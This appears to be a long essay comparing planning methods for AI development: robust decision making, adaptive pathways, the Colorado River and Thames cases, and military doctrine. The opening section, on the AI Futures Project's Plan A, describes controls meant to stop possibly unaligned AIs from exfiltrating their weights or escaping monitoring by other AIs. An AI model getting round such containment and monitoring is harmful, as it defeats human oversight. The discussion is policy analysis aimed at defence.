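Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario is deliberately unrealistic in having the US government make only good choices. Everyone else behaves naturally and cheats when it benefits them, so the deal with China has to work without trust. The two governments can control new chips because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. They can find most existing chips because they are in enormous data centres, and can trace many of the rest through sales records. The equipment for monitoring the data centres would take a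 year or two to develop. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the increase in the cost of each new data centre at 0.1% to 1%.

The plan is just as specific about the pause at genius-level AI. The authors don't assume that these systems are aligned. They would make the data centres' connections so slow that copying out a model's weights would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the systems did and report anything suspicious to human monitors. The authors don't think these measures would hold a superintelligence, so they would postpone building one.

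The authors give two reasons besides hidden chips for limiting the delay. One is that the deal could fall apart. The main nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia held for a few decades and then lapsed in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The other is that, as chips and algorithms improved, someone might eventually be able to train a dangerous AI on a few scattered supercomputers that no inspector would find.

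The authors call the plan a recommendation and hedge it in other ways too. They sketch alternatives, including a longer halt called Plan S. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of them said Plan S "might even be better than Plan A." They also admit that they remain quite uncertain about secret projects and that team members had different intuitions about them.

An obvious objection to Plan A is that nobody can script fourteen years of world politics. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, concedes on Astral Codex Ten that it is "a crazy thing to try releasing". The defence he remembers best from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, is that Plan A is meant to be a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or weakening safety rules, people can ask where that policy leads and whether the result would be as good as Plan A. The plan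 doesn't have to come true to be used this way, but it does have to be workable, or no honest proposal can meet the standard it sets. Its workability is open to doubt, because it assumes a government that makes only good choices.

Another charge is that Plan A relies too heavily on controlling chips. The commenter who feared a breakthrough in learning algorithms wanted penalties for researchers who share new discoveries. One reply was that Plan A already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. One of Plan A's authors added that restricting what researchers may say would probably make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to tougher measures if political support appeared. Someone else asked what would keep the deal in place if the two governments kept such a breakthrough to themselves, since each could then run superintelligent AI in secret. The first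 commenter conceded that this would be very bad and mainly hoped to gain time.

The participants didn't settle the argument, but within a few replies they had identified the questions it depended on, including how far better algorithms depend on large amounts of computing power and whether secrecy would make the deal more or less stable. They could get that far because the scenario specified what governments would control and what they would leave open. A staff member at Lightcone, which helped produce the scenario, wrote that it wasn't the best plan they had seen but was the best anyone had written up in such detail.

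Plan A doesn't give the public what critics want from developers, because its recommendations are mostly for governments. Anthropic or OpenAI could endorse all of it and still have no power to inspect a data centre in China. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments hadn't acted. A developer that supports Plan A therefore also needs to explain what it will do if the governments don't act.

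## Robust decision making: choosing a strategy without agreed probabilities

Shah and the developers' critics disagree about how much of the future a developer can honestly describe in a plan. People who favour adaptive plans think a developer can choose sensibly between strategies before anyone settles that question. Their best-developed analytical method is robust decision making, which doesn't require people to agree at the start on how likely each future is. Analysts test each strategy in many possible futures, find where it fails and use what they learn to improve it.

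### From combat simulations to stress tests

The method grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s, when the institute was working hard on computer simulations of combat. After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982, a British task force set off on a two-month voyage to retake them. Everyone knew which forces each side had, so sceptics at RAND challenged the modellers to predict the war before it started. The modellers declined, saying their simulations were for insight rather than prediction. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

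In 1993 Steven Bankes of RAND distinguished models that gather enough established facts to stand in for the real world from exploratory models, which show what would follow from many different assumptions. People can use an exploratory model to learn which assumptions would make a strategy fail, even if they can't use it to predict what will happen. In their 2003 book *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Bankes turned this idea into a method for long-term policy.

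Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, calls the usual order of analysis "predict then act". Experts first agree on what conditions to expect, then look for the best decision under those conditions and check how much it depends on them. In robust decision making, people start by proposing a strategy, then test it under many conditions and revise it. They only have to agree on what to do. Two engineers who disagree about whether traffic will double might both support a bridge with room for a second deck.

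Lempert warns that when uncertainty is deep, the usual order tends to make people underestimate it, and rival forecasts can lead to gridlock. He also warns of "misplaced concreteness", which can blind decision-makers to surprises. Shah's side has a similar fear about detailed plans, but Lempert responds by examining more futures in detail, without treating any of them as the forecast.

### How the analysis works

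The analysts begin by framing the decision with the people who will have to make it or live with it. They write down the uncertain factors outside the decision-maker's control, the available options, how the two together produce results (usually in the form of a computer model), and the measures of success. In one of Lempert's examples, the Sacramento region had a transport plan that relied on targeted investment and more compact growth to meet goals for mobility, equity and greenhouse gas emissions by 2035. Its success depended partly on things the region didn't control, such as the fuel efficiency of cars.

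The analysts then run each strategy through many futures, each of which is one combination of values for the uncertain factors. Ten factors with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations, so analysts often test a sample chosen to cover the range.

Analysts can compare strategies by computing regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a given future than the best available strategy would. If the best strategy scores 90 in some future and another scores 70, the second has a regret of 20 in that future. A strategy's maximum regret is its largest regret across all the futures. A strategy with a low maximum regret scores close to the best strategy in every future, though it may not be the best in any of them. Other analysts set a minimum standard for each goal and count the futures in which a strategy meets it.

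The next step is scenario discovery, a search for the conditions under which a strategy fails. Suppose a strategy fails in 300 of 1,000 futures. Officials couldn't do much with a list of 300 failures, so an algorithm looks for a short description that fits most of them, such as "fuel efficiency improves slowly and driving increases quickly as the economy grows". One common algorithm starts with all 1,000 futures and repeatedly removes a small group with the highest or lowest values of one factor, each time choosing the group whose removal most raises the share of failures among the remaining futures.

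Suppose the final description fits 328 futures, and the strategy fails in 246 of them. Its density is the share of those futures in which the strategy fails, or 75% (246 of 328). Its coverage is the share of all failures that the description includes, or 82% (246 of 300). Officials would often worry about futures in which the strategy works if density were low, and would miss many of the ways the strategy can fail if coverage were low. A narrower description usually has higher density but lower coverage. Analysts also try to keep the number of conditions small enough for people to understand.

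In Sacramento, the futures in which the plan met its goals differed from the others mainly in fuel efficiency and in how much the amount of driving changed with its cost and with economic growth, so planners could concentrate on those factors. In general, planners may add a safeguard against the failures they have found, prepare an alternative in case the dangerous conditions appear, or look for a new strategy. They then test the revised strategies, often in additional futures.

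### A worked example with four futures

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer can go at full speed, follow a fixed plan set now, or develop its models in stages, continuing only after checks at each stage. It doesn't know whether AI will progress slowly or fast, or whether alignment will be easy or hard. Its analysts score each strategy in each future from 0 (the worst result) to 100 (the best). The table shows each score, followed by the regret in brackets.

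| Strategy | Slow progress, easy alignment | Slow progress, hard alignment | Fast progress, easy alignment | Fast progress, hard alignment | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 100 (0) | 40 (45) | 90 (0) | 0 (50) | 50 |
| Fixed plan | 90 (10) | 85 (0) | 40 (50) | 10 (40) | 50 |
| Staged development with checks | 80 (20) | 70 (15) | 70 (20) | 50 (0) | 20 |

Staged development is the best strategy in only one of the four futures, but it never falls more than 20 points behind. Full speed and the fixed plan can each fall 50 points behind. The fixed plan does badly if progress is fast but very well if progress is slow, because the developer then has time to carry out the steps it wrote down.

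If someone at the company objects that some of these futures are much more likely than others, the analysts can work out which probabilities would change the decision. Let *p* be the chance that alignment is hard, and suppose that slow and fast progress are equally likely in either case. Full speed then averages 95 if alignment is easy and 20 if it is hard, so its expected score is 95 − 75*p*. Staged development averages 75 and 60, so its expected score is 75 − 15*p*. Full speed does better only if 60*p* is less than 20, so the chance of hard alignment must be below one third.

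An employee who puts that chance at 40% and another who puts it at 90% disagree widely about the danger, but both should prefer staged development to full speed. They only need to judge whether the chance is above or below one third, which is much easier than agreeing on a figure such as 37.4%. If they can't tell because they think the chance is very close to one third, the two strategies have almost the same expected score, so the choice matters less.

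The threshold also depends, but only moderately, on how likely fast progress is. It would be about 29% if progress were certain to be fast and 40% if progress were certain to be slow. Employees who are confident that the chance of hard alignment is above 40% can therefore prefer staging to full speed even if they disagree about timelines. Timelines matter more when evaluating the fixed plan. If alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard, the fixed plan has the highest expected score when the chance of slow progress is above about 74%. So a company that is confident it has plenty of time has a good reason to follow a fixed plan.

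### Two rounds on the Colorado River

Analysts have applied the method to many public decisions. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) used it to plan a mix of munitions and found one strategy robust over a wide range of futures. One of the largest applications concerns the Colorado River, which supplies water to about 40 million people in the United States and Mexico.

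In a study finished in 2012, the federal Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the Colorado River examined whether it could meet their needs until 2060. With RAND's help, they combined many possible river flows with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate, giving 23,508 futures. A main goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind Hoover Dam, above an elevation of 1,000 feet.

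Scenario discovery showed that, under the existing rules, the lower part of the basin was vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow averaged less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot, or about 1,230 cubic metres.) The historical record already contained these conditions, so the warning didn't depend on an unusual theory of climate change.

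In 2015 Evan Bloom, a researcher at RAND's graduate school, compared the regret of several strategies. Regret was high in dry futures if current management continued, and in wet futures if every proposed measure was carried out. Strategies that added measures only when reservoirs or flows fell to certain levels were more balanced, although some still did too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest. Bloom also found a threshold like the one in the worked example. If the chance of a severe decline in the river's flow reached about 30%, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic ones, such as water markets and new technologies.

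Later events supported the warning. The river averaged only 12.4 million acre-feet a year from 2000 to 2024, and its two main reservoirs fell to historically low levels even though the region had carried out some of the low-regret measures from the 2012 study. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Operational Guidelines and Strategies for Lake Powell and Lake Mead* (July 2026) concluded that the rules in force since 2007 had not been robust enough.

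Officials used the method again to prepare the new rules. Scientists don't agree on how fast the river will dry or on how to assign probabilities to its future flows, so the Bureau of Reclamation judged each option by whether it performed acceptably across a broad range of conditions. It also released an online tool that let anyone design a strategy for operating the reservoirs.

After four years of consultation, the states still had no long-term agreement. *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) described the negotiations as deadlocked during the river's worst water year on record. On August 21, the Interior Department (2026) adopted a ten-year framework under which officials expect to write new operating rules every two years. The Bureau of Reclamation's proposed version allowed cuts of up to 3 million acre-feet a year to Arizona, California and Nevada, which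 normally share 7.5 million.

This is a mixed record for a method whose supporters hope it will help people agree on decisions. Analysts could show the states that they might have to use much less water, but that didn't settle which states should make the cuts. Similarly, companies could all accept that someone should slow down and still refuse to go first.

### Choosing the futures

Critics can fairly object that analysts who avoid predicting the future still decide which futures to test. Suppose someone adds a fifth future to the worked example, in which a reckless rival builds superintelligence first unless the developer goes at full speed. In that future, full speed scores 70 and the other strategies score 10. Staged development's maximum regret rises to 60, while full speed's stays at 50. Full speed now has the lowest maximum regret, no matter how unlikely the new future is.

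Probabilities can help once the analysts know what the decision depends on. If the original four futures are equally likely, full speed has a higher expected score than staging only when the chance of the fifth is more than one in seven. The developer's staff can then debate whether a reckless rival is that likely to win, and whether full speed would prevent it.

The choice also mattered on the Colorado. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Approach to Hydrologic Uncertainty* (2026) explains how officials settled on 400 possible sequences of river flow. They took 200 from three existing sets, which drew on flows since 1988, climate models and a pattern of long-term drying. An algorithm then picked another 200 to differ as much as possible from those already chosen. Before the last round of picking, officials removed 996 of the 5,600 candidates because some of their flows were dubiously high and would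 have made the whole set wetter.

That was a defensible judgment call. Some experts objected from the other direction, and Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don’t go far enough* (2026) reports their view that the flow estimates didn't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. Conservation groups were more positive, and Audubon (2026) published comments on the draft praising the analysis for no longer assuming that the river would soon recover. Because the bureau had published its selection rules, each side could say what it thought was right or wrong with them.

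Analysts can also look for futures that existing scenarios leave out. Researchers working with the Bureau of Reclamation compared the available sets of river flows and found that none combined a long-term decline with variability as high as in the past or higher. They built a set of 100 flow sequences that did, and officials made it the reference case for studying how each option could fail.

### False precision inside the method

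Like a detailed plan, a computer model can make guesses look like knowledge. If a strategy for the Colorado fails in 100 of the 400 futures, that doesn't mean it has a 25% chance of failing, because officials picked half of the futures for being different from the rest. A reader who sees "fails in 25% of futures" could easily miss this.

The scores are open to the same criticism. In the worked example, staged development scores 50 if progress is fast and alignment is hard, which assumes that the checks usually reveal the danger in time. If they don't, the score might be 0. Staging would then do better than full speed only if the chance of hard alignment was above about 57%, instead of one third. An employee who puts that chance at 40% would have to switch from staging to full speed because of a single score that nobody can measure.

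Regret can also hide a disaster, because it only compares the strategies on the list with one another. With the score of 0, staging would still have the lowest maximum regret of the three, since the others do almost as badly when progress is fast and alignment is hard. Its regret in that future would be only 10, the score of the best option on the list, even if 0 means that everyone dies. A result like that is a reason to ask what is missing from the list, such as not building the system at all. The minimum standards revealed this sort of problem on the Colorado, where, according to the Bureau of Reclamation, even unprecedented cuts might not be enough to stabilise the reservoirs in the driest futures.

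Lempert replies, in part, that people shouldn't use these models to predict. Analysts vary the doubtful scores along with everything else, and if changing one score changes a conclusion, they know they need better evidence for that score. In the worked example, the developer would learn that its choice depends heavily on whether its checks work. This is a good answer as long as the analysts show officials the whole range of results, but it is less convincing if a busy executive reads only the table.

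Lempert also wants people with different values to do the exercise together. He describes an imaginary town that must decide whether to allow development that would bring money but could pollute its lake. Analysts first look for good strategies for each of three groups. One trusts expert management, another thinks nature is fragile, and the third thinks nature can recover by itself. The analysts then calculate how much each group would regret the strategies chosen by the others, and look for a compromise that all three would regret little. One candidate caps pollution at a constant level until development becomes cleaner.

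People who disagree about AI could do something similar. Those who fear a long delay because AI might cure diseases could fill in one set of scores, and those who mainly fear an AI takeover could fill in another. They might find a strategy both groups can accept, or discover that their disagreement is about values and no forecast would settle it.

### Futures that nobody has listed

Robust decision making doesn't answer Shah's point about problems that nobody has thought of. Analysts can test a strategy against extreme values, but only for factors they have already identified.

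Lempert accepts this in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, which starts from the premise that both experts and decision-makers "are sure to be surprised". He recommends revising decisions as people learn and using many models, which may help because a danger missing from one can appear in another. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) adds that people can manage uncertainty by choosing their actions well instead of relying on science to reduce it. For example, a developer that doesn't know what might go wrong can favour strategies that leave it able to stop.

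Lempert thinks rejecting formal analysis is worse than using it. People who reject it still have to choose, and he argues in *How Do You Give Expert Advice in Transformational Times?* (2025) that unaided intuition will fail them in a period of drastic change. The same applies to a company that proceeds one model at a time, because it is also betting on some futures rather than others.

Water managers can learn from surprises more easily than developers of superintelligence could. They know that a surprise will mean too much water or too little, and they can measure both. They can also raise or lower the next year's deliveries. A developer might not recognise a problem like Shah's example from anthropics when it arose, and might be unable to undo a mistake about it.

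## Assumptions, signposts and triggers: plans built to change course

The most balanced strategies for the Colorado River added measures only when reservoirs or flows fell to certain levels. Analysts can show that such a strategy does well, but someone still has to choose the levels, monitor the reservoirs and flows, and have the measures ready. Planners have developed three related methods for this work. In the oldest, they take an existing plan and identify what must be true for it to succeed.

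### The assumptions under a plan

James Dewar and his colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army, which was trying to plan 30 years ahead. The Army had been projecting current trends forward, which was reasonable during the Cold War but a poor guide once the Soviet bloc collapsed. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) recommends that planners start from their current assumptions, because they can know what those are.

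The planners first list their assumptions, the statements about the future that the plan rests on. An assumption is important if the organisation would have to change the plan significantly when that assumption proved false. A later book, *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002), calls such assumptions "load-bearing". The planners then identify the vulnerable assumptions, which a plausible event could make false within the planning horizon. They concentrate on assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable.

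Dewar explains the remaining steps with a plan for a romantic dinner on a restaurant's patio. A signpost is an event or threshold that shows an assumption may be failing, such as a morning forecast of rain. A shaping action helps keep an assumption true, such as having an unreliable car repaired before the dinner. A hedging action prepares for the assumption to fail, such as asking a neighbour in advance to lend a car. Hobbhahn's sketch for AI developers includes a shaping action, making sacrifices to keep a model's reasoning readable, and a hedging action, preparing control methods in case the reasoning becomes unreadable.

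When the RAND team tried the method on a draft of the Army's future operational concept, they found 23 assumptions, only 15 of which the drafters had written down. Dewar and colleagues published a sample of nine and concluded that only the unwritten ones were arguably important, including the assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective. People rarely write down a belief they can't imagine being wrong about, so a list of stated assumptions can leave out dangerous ones.

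To learn what might overturn the assumptions, the team asked 16 experts to imagine waking up after a 30-year sleep. Each expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the new world before guessing what the Army's role had become. The questions showed which changes the experts thought possible without requiring them to predict any. The team turned four of these changes into scenarios, including one in which the United Nations had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

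Signposts were easier to find for some scenarios than for others. A rival would probably demonstrate a new countermeasure to American weapons before putting it into service, and analysts knew roughly how long it takes to get from demonstration to service. But a single UN peacekeeping mission wouldn't show that the UN was taking over, and the participants in an Army workshop couldn't think of any one event that would. Dewar and colleagues want signposts to be unambiguous and hard to fake, but they accept that planners will sometimes have to weigh many small signs.

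The evidence that the method works is mostly anecdotal. Dewar and colleagues admit that nobody can prove a planning method's worth in the short term, so they judge theirs by whether planners find it useful. They also describe how the oil company Shell used similar ideas when considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic. Shell's planners worried that a political opening in the Soviet Union would bring cheap gas to Europe, so they watched for the rise of reformers such as Mikhail Gorbachev. Shell also cut the platform's cost and avoided overpaying for oil fields. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves for half what they had cost six months earlier.

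In late 2000, Dewar advised a manufacturer whose plans appeared to assume that the economic boom would continue. The head of planning agreed to consider a downturn, but the market fell before the company had finished doing so.

Assumption-based planning also gives advocates of detailed plans a new argument. Dewar and colleagues find the method more useful for mature plans, because a tentative plan, or one that ignores limits on resources, is less likely to reveal the critical trade-offs. For example, if a developer hasn't decided how much to rely on monitoring, nobody can tell how well the developer assumes it will work.

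### Deciding on the response beforehand

In 2001 Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave of RAND Europe proposed building these ideas into a plan from the start. Their method, now usually called dynamic adaptive planning, begins with a goal, a definition of success and a basic plan. The planners then look for ways the plan could fail. They act at once on problems that are nearly certain and hedge against the others. Finally, they choose signposts, set a trigger for each one, and prepare a response to each trigger.

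An airport that expects more traffic might plan a new runway. Noise is nearly certain, so the airport pays to insulate nearby homes straight away. Its largest airline might leave, so the airport designs its new terminal to suit other airlines too. It starts building the runway only when traffic passes 450,000 flights a year, and it stops buying land if the largest airline cuts its flights by a quarter. The managers can still dispute these numbers, but they do so before anyone has spent money on the runway.

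Walker and his colleagues also provide for events that undermine the whole plan. If a pandemic grounds most flights for two years, adjusting the runway schedule won't be enough, and the managers have to reassess the plan from the beginning. Reassessment is the only kind of response planners can prepare for the unforeseen problems that worry Shah. Although they can't say what the new plan will contain, they can decide in advance who has the authority to stop work and call for one.

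### Routes that stay open and routes that close

A third method concerns the order of actions. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines Walker's approach with a way of mapping sequences of policies. Planners look for each policy's adaptation tipping point, the point at which changing conditions stop the policy from meeting its objectives. They often draw the result like a metro map, where each line is a policy and the stations are points at which they can change to another one (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019, *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*).

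Suppose a coastal town has worked out how much sea-level rise each of its possible defences can handle.

| Defence | Tipping point | Lasts, if the sea rises 0.5 cm a year | Lasts, if the sea rises 2 cm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present dike | 30 cm | 60 years | 15 years |
| Raised dike | 70 cm | 140 years | 35 years |
| Storm barrier | 150 cm | 300 years | 75 years |

The town can draw the map without knowing how fast the sea will rise, because the tipping points are set in centimetres of rise. It needs an estimate of the speed only to work out when the sea will reach them. People who disagree about the climate can therefore agree on the map and on the first step.

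Some first steps rule out later ones, though. If the town lets developers build houses right behind the dike, it may never have room to widen the dike enough to raise it. If it raises the dike and then needs the barrier 20 years later, it pays for both. The planners compare whole routes, and may reject the cheapest defence for the next 20 years because it makes the next step much more expensive. They may also pay to keep options open, for example by leaving a strip of land empty.

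Haasnoot and colleagues drew up such a plan for the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. It showed that the method could handle a real, complicated region, though *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* concluded only that the approach was worth using and testing further.

### How early a trigger has to be

A trigger set at the point of failure is too late, because people need time to respond. It has to lie below the limit by at least as much as conditions will change during the lead time. For steady change, the highest safe trigger is:

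*trigger = limit − (rate of change × lead time)*

Suppose a town's defences stop being adequate once the sea has risen 100 cm, and the sea is rising by 1 cm a year. Officials need 5 years to confirm a reading, 5 to agree on a response and 20 to build new defences. The lead time is 30 years, so they must start when the rise reaches 70 cm. If they wait until 90 cm, the town will spend 20 years with inadequate defences.

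The rule depends on the estimates people put into it. If the officials take 15 years to agree instead of 5, the rise will be 110 cm when the new defences are ready. If the sea starts rising at 2 cm a year just after they reach the trigger, they will have 15 years to do a 30-year job. They could guard against this by lowering the trigger to 40 cm, but if the sea keeps rising at 1 cm a year, they will finish 30 years before they need to. A low trigger makes sense when being late would be far worse than wasting money. Triggers are harder to set for something that grows exponentially, as some measures of AI do, because it can change more during the lead time than in all the years before it.

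Sometimes conditions have already passed the trigger that the rule gives, so people should act now. Dewar and colleagues test for this without a formula by asking whether there will be any warning that an assumption is failing, and whether the warning will come early enough for the action to work. If there will be no warning, they ask whether people could act quickly enough after the failure. If the answers are unfavourable, they advise considering the action in the current planning cycle.

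### The Thames

London has one of the best-known adaptive plans. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners in 2012. According to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the defences protect 1.42 million people and include the Thames Barrier, whose gates close when a very high tide is coming. Officials want to keep closures to an average of 50 a year, because more would leave too little time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. If they raise the river walls upstream, they can leave the gates open on more tides.

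The Thames Estuary 2100 plan specifies how high the defences must be at each stage, and officials change only the dates. They check ten indicators every five years, including sea level, river flows, barrier closures and the condition of the walls, and review the whole plan every ten years. The first full review led to several changes in April 2023, which the Environment Agency lists in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*. In August 2026 the press reported that senior officials at the agency expected to need a new barrier sooner than planned.

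| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan | Officials' view, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 | |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 | |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 | |
| Have the replacement or upgrade working | 2070 | 2070 | 2050 to 2060 |

The 2023 changes are good evidence that a published plan can be revised. The Environment Agency brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years because the sea was rising faster, and did so 27 years before the new deadline. It also reopened the choice of what to do about the barrier. The 2012 plan had favoured two options, but the costs and benefits of all the options had since become more similar.

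The revision still took five years. Climate scientists published the new projections in 2018, the agency reported on its indicators in 2021, and the new deadlines came out in 2023. Five years is a small part of a plan that runs to 2100, but it would be most of the planning horizon for a fast-moving technology. The agency had also underestimated how long it would take to plan the downstream defences. It had allowed 5 years and now allows 10 to 15. To meet the 2040 deadline, officials have to start planning by 2030 at the latest, and possibly by 2025.

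Several of the indicators were hard to interpret. The agency found that 93% of the river flows it analysed had increased over 30 years, but it couldn't tell whether this was a lasting change or chance. The number of barrier closures also varies widely from year to year. Operators closed the barrier 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, but in most years they close it five times or fewer, and in 2021 the agency found no statistically significant increase in closures. The hydrologist Hannah Cloke said in PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?* that those 50 closures "were not planned for at all" and could easily happen again.

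False alarms are a problem here too, because operators close the barrier as a precaution when they aren't sure whether a tide will be high enough to need it, and each closure counts towards the 50. The agency therefore wants every forecast to be within 20 cm of the actual tide by 2040. In the five years to 2021, forecasts were this accurate for almost all high tides. If the agency can't reduce precautionary closures, it may have to raise the upstream walls even sooner.

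More seriously, an assumption can fail in a way planners weren't concentrating on. In 2021 the agency thought the new sea-level projections were unlikely to affect the 2070 date for the barrier. According to Rosanes's *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, the officials' concern in 2026 was that operators had used the gates more often than expected and so worn them out faster. Greenwich Wire (2026) reports that the officials have told ministers of this concern.

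Rosanes writes that construction could take up to 30 years, and Cloke notes that the original barrier opened 31 years after the North Sea flood of 1953. With a 30-year lead time, the government has to decide by 2030 if London needs a new barrier by 2060, and should have decided by 2020 if London needs it by 2050. The official deadline for deciding is 2040, which is 30 years before the old date of 2070.

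Rosanes also reports that closures may reach 50 a year by 2035, fifteen years before the deadline for raising the upstream walls. Officials can gain some time by no longer closing the barrier to reduce river flooding in west London, a use the plan phases out by 2035. e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood* reports that Ivan Haigh, who studies sea levels, was fairly confident the barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if officials did this, improved their forecasts and at some point raised London's walls.

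So far, warning signs on the Thames have led to revised dates more readily than to construction. One reason is the cost of a new barrier, which officials think could be at least £20 billion, more than twice the earlier public estimates. Nobody has settled who will pay. Another reason is that the agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences. In 2021 the share of defences in acceptable condition had slipped to 97.5%, just below the 98% target, but outside London the agency had no express power to make other owners repair their walls.

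### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands makes one official, the Delta Commissioner, responsible for its adaptive plan. The commissioner proposes measures every year, ministers present them to parliament, and a dedicated fund helps pay for them. The government adopted the plan's main strategies in 2014 and reviews them every six years.

The Dutch have used the plan to put off some expensive commitments. In 2008 a government committee advised letting the level of the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake, rise by as much as 1.5 metres so that water could keep draining into a rising sea. The programme chose instead to pump water out and hold the lake's average winter level steady until at least 2050, and it left open a much smaller rise after that. Officials also keep land along some rivers free of new buildings because they may later need it to store or channel water.

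Choosing signposts has been difficult because the floods that matter most are rare. If the chance of an extreme flood doubled from 1% to 2% a year, the chance of seeing none for 30 years would fall only from 74% to 55%, so 30 years without one would be weak evidence that the risk had not doubled. Planners need to watch something that changes earlier and more steadily, such as average sea level or the loss of ice in Antarctica.

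Even a change in average sea level can take a long time to detect. Dutch researchers established only in the early 2020s that the rise along their coast had sped up from about 1.8 to 2.9 millimetres a year, a change they dated to the early 1990s. This delay did little harm in itself, because using the old rate over a lead time of 30 years would put a trigger only about 3 cm too high. A similar delay in noticing a much larger acceleration could be disastrous.

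The programme began preparing for faster sea-level rise without waiting for tide gauges to show it. After research in 2016 suggested that Antarctica might lose ice much faster than scientists had expected, experts warned the commissioner, and in 2019 the government started a research programme on how to cope. The first full review, in 2020, kept the main strategies with limited changes. This was a sensible response to an uncertain warning, but it doesn't show whether the country would make a large and unpopular change if a signpost indicated that one was needed.

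Another difficulty, according to people who worked on the programme, is keeping local authorities and businesses committed once national policy moves from a fixed blueprint to an adaptive plan. A town may hesitate to spend money on its part of a strategy that the government might revise in six years. Planners can reduce this problem by stating which actions are firm and what would lead them to change the others.

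### What a plan needs in order to be adaptive

Almost anyone can promise to adapt. Together, these methods and the two cases support a stricter standard, under which an adaptive plan has six parts:

1. **Stated assumptions**, worded so that people could discover that one is false.
2. **Signposts** for the assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, with someone assigned to watch them.
3. **Thresholds** that leave enough lead time, including the time people need to agree.
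4. **Prepared actions** that people could begin as soon as a signpost reaches its threshold.
5. **A named decider** who has the authority and the money to begin them.
6. **A review date** that holds even if every signpost looks fine.

The Thames plan has good signposts and reviews but a weaker decider, since the agency needs ministers to pay for a barrier and hundreds of owners to maintain their walls. The Dutch plan has a stronger decider, although its commissioner still depends on ministers and parliament. A company that says only that it will update its approach as it learns more has none of the six parts. American judges have rejected some environmental plans because officials similarly promised to adapt without specifying when or how.

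A plan that meets this standard, like a hospital's evacuation plan, must be detailed but requires little prediction. The main exception is setting the thresholds, which depends on estimates of how fast conditions will change and how long a response will take.

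## Military planning doctrine as a model

Armed forces have more reason than flood engineers to distrust detailed plans, because an enemy studies a defence and looks for a way around it, while the sea doesn't react to London's flood wall. They still write some very detailed plans, and they explain in their manuals where detail helps and where it does harm.

### What Moltke and Eisenhower meant

People who argue against planning often quote the line "No plan survives contact with the enemy", a paraphrase of Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff in the wars that unified Germany. Moltke wrote in 1871 that no operational plan "extends with any certainty beyond the first contact with the main hostile force" (as translated on WIST, a website of sourced quotations). He reasoned that the outcome of the first battle changes the situation too much for anyone to predict what follows.

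Moltke was describing how far ahead a commander can be certain, and he planned in detail up to that point. In the same essay he warned that an army can hardly ever correct a mistake in how it first assembles, and said that commanders can work out these arrangements long in advance. He had been doing so for years. In *War Plans*, Howard describes Moltke's preparations in 1858 for a French invasion, which included an estimate that Prussia would need 33 days to mobilise an adequate force and would have to abandon the left bank of the Rhine. For a later war against both France and Russia, according to StrategyPage, Moltke would have sent nine army corps east and kept seven in Alsace and Lorraine. The plan assumed that France would start on the defensive, but assigned two more corps to guard the border with the Low Countries in case it didn't.

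The other saying is Dwight Eisenhower's "Plans are worthless, but planning is everything". The Eisenhower Library traces it to a speech he gave as president in November 1957 to the National Defense Executive Reserve, a group of civilians who would take government posts in an emergency. He said he had heard it long ago in the Army. The blog post *Plans are worthless, but planning is everything* (2019) retells the story he used to introduce it. Before the First World War, American officers trained on maps of Alsace-Lorraine. Reformers decided the region was irrelevant and switched to maps of the United States, a few years before the army fought in Alsace-Lorraine.

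Officers couldn't have predicted the course of that war from the old exercises, but those who had done them would have known the ground. Shtar quotes more of the speech in a post of the same name. Eisenhower told his audience that an emergency is by definition unexpected, so the first step is to take the plans off the shelf and "throw them out the window". But he said that people who haven't been planning can't start to work, "intelligently at least". In his *Remarks at Annual Dinner of the Association of State Planning and Development* (1959), he called planning indispensable and was struck by how many people found the word "a little phony".

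Eisenhower's remark doesn't justify a developer's refusal to publish its plans. He was praising what planners learn rather than the document they produce, but he was talking to the people who would have to do the work. If a company's safety team plans constantly but never writes down its conclusions, everyone outside the team is left unprepared.

### How much detail the manuals ask for

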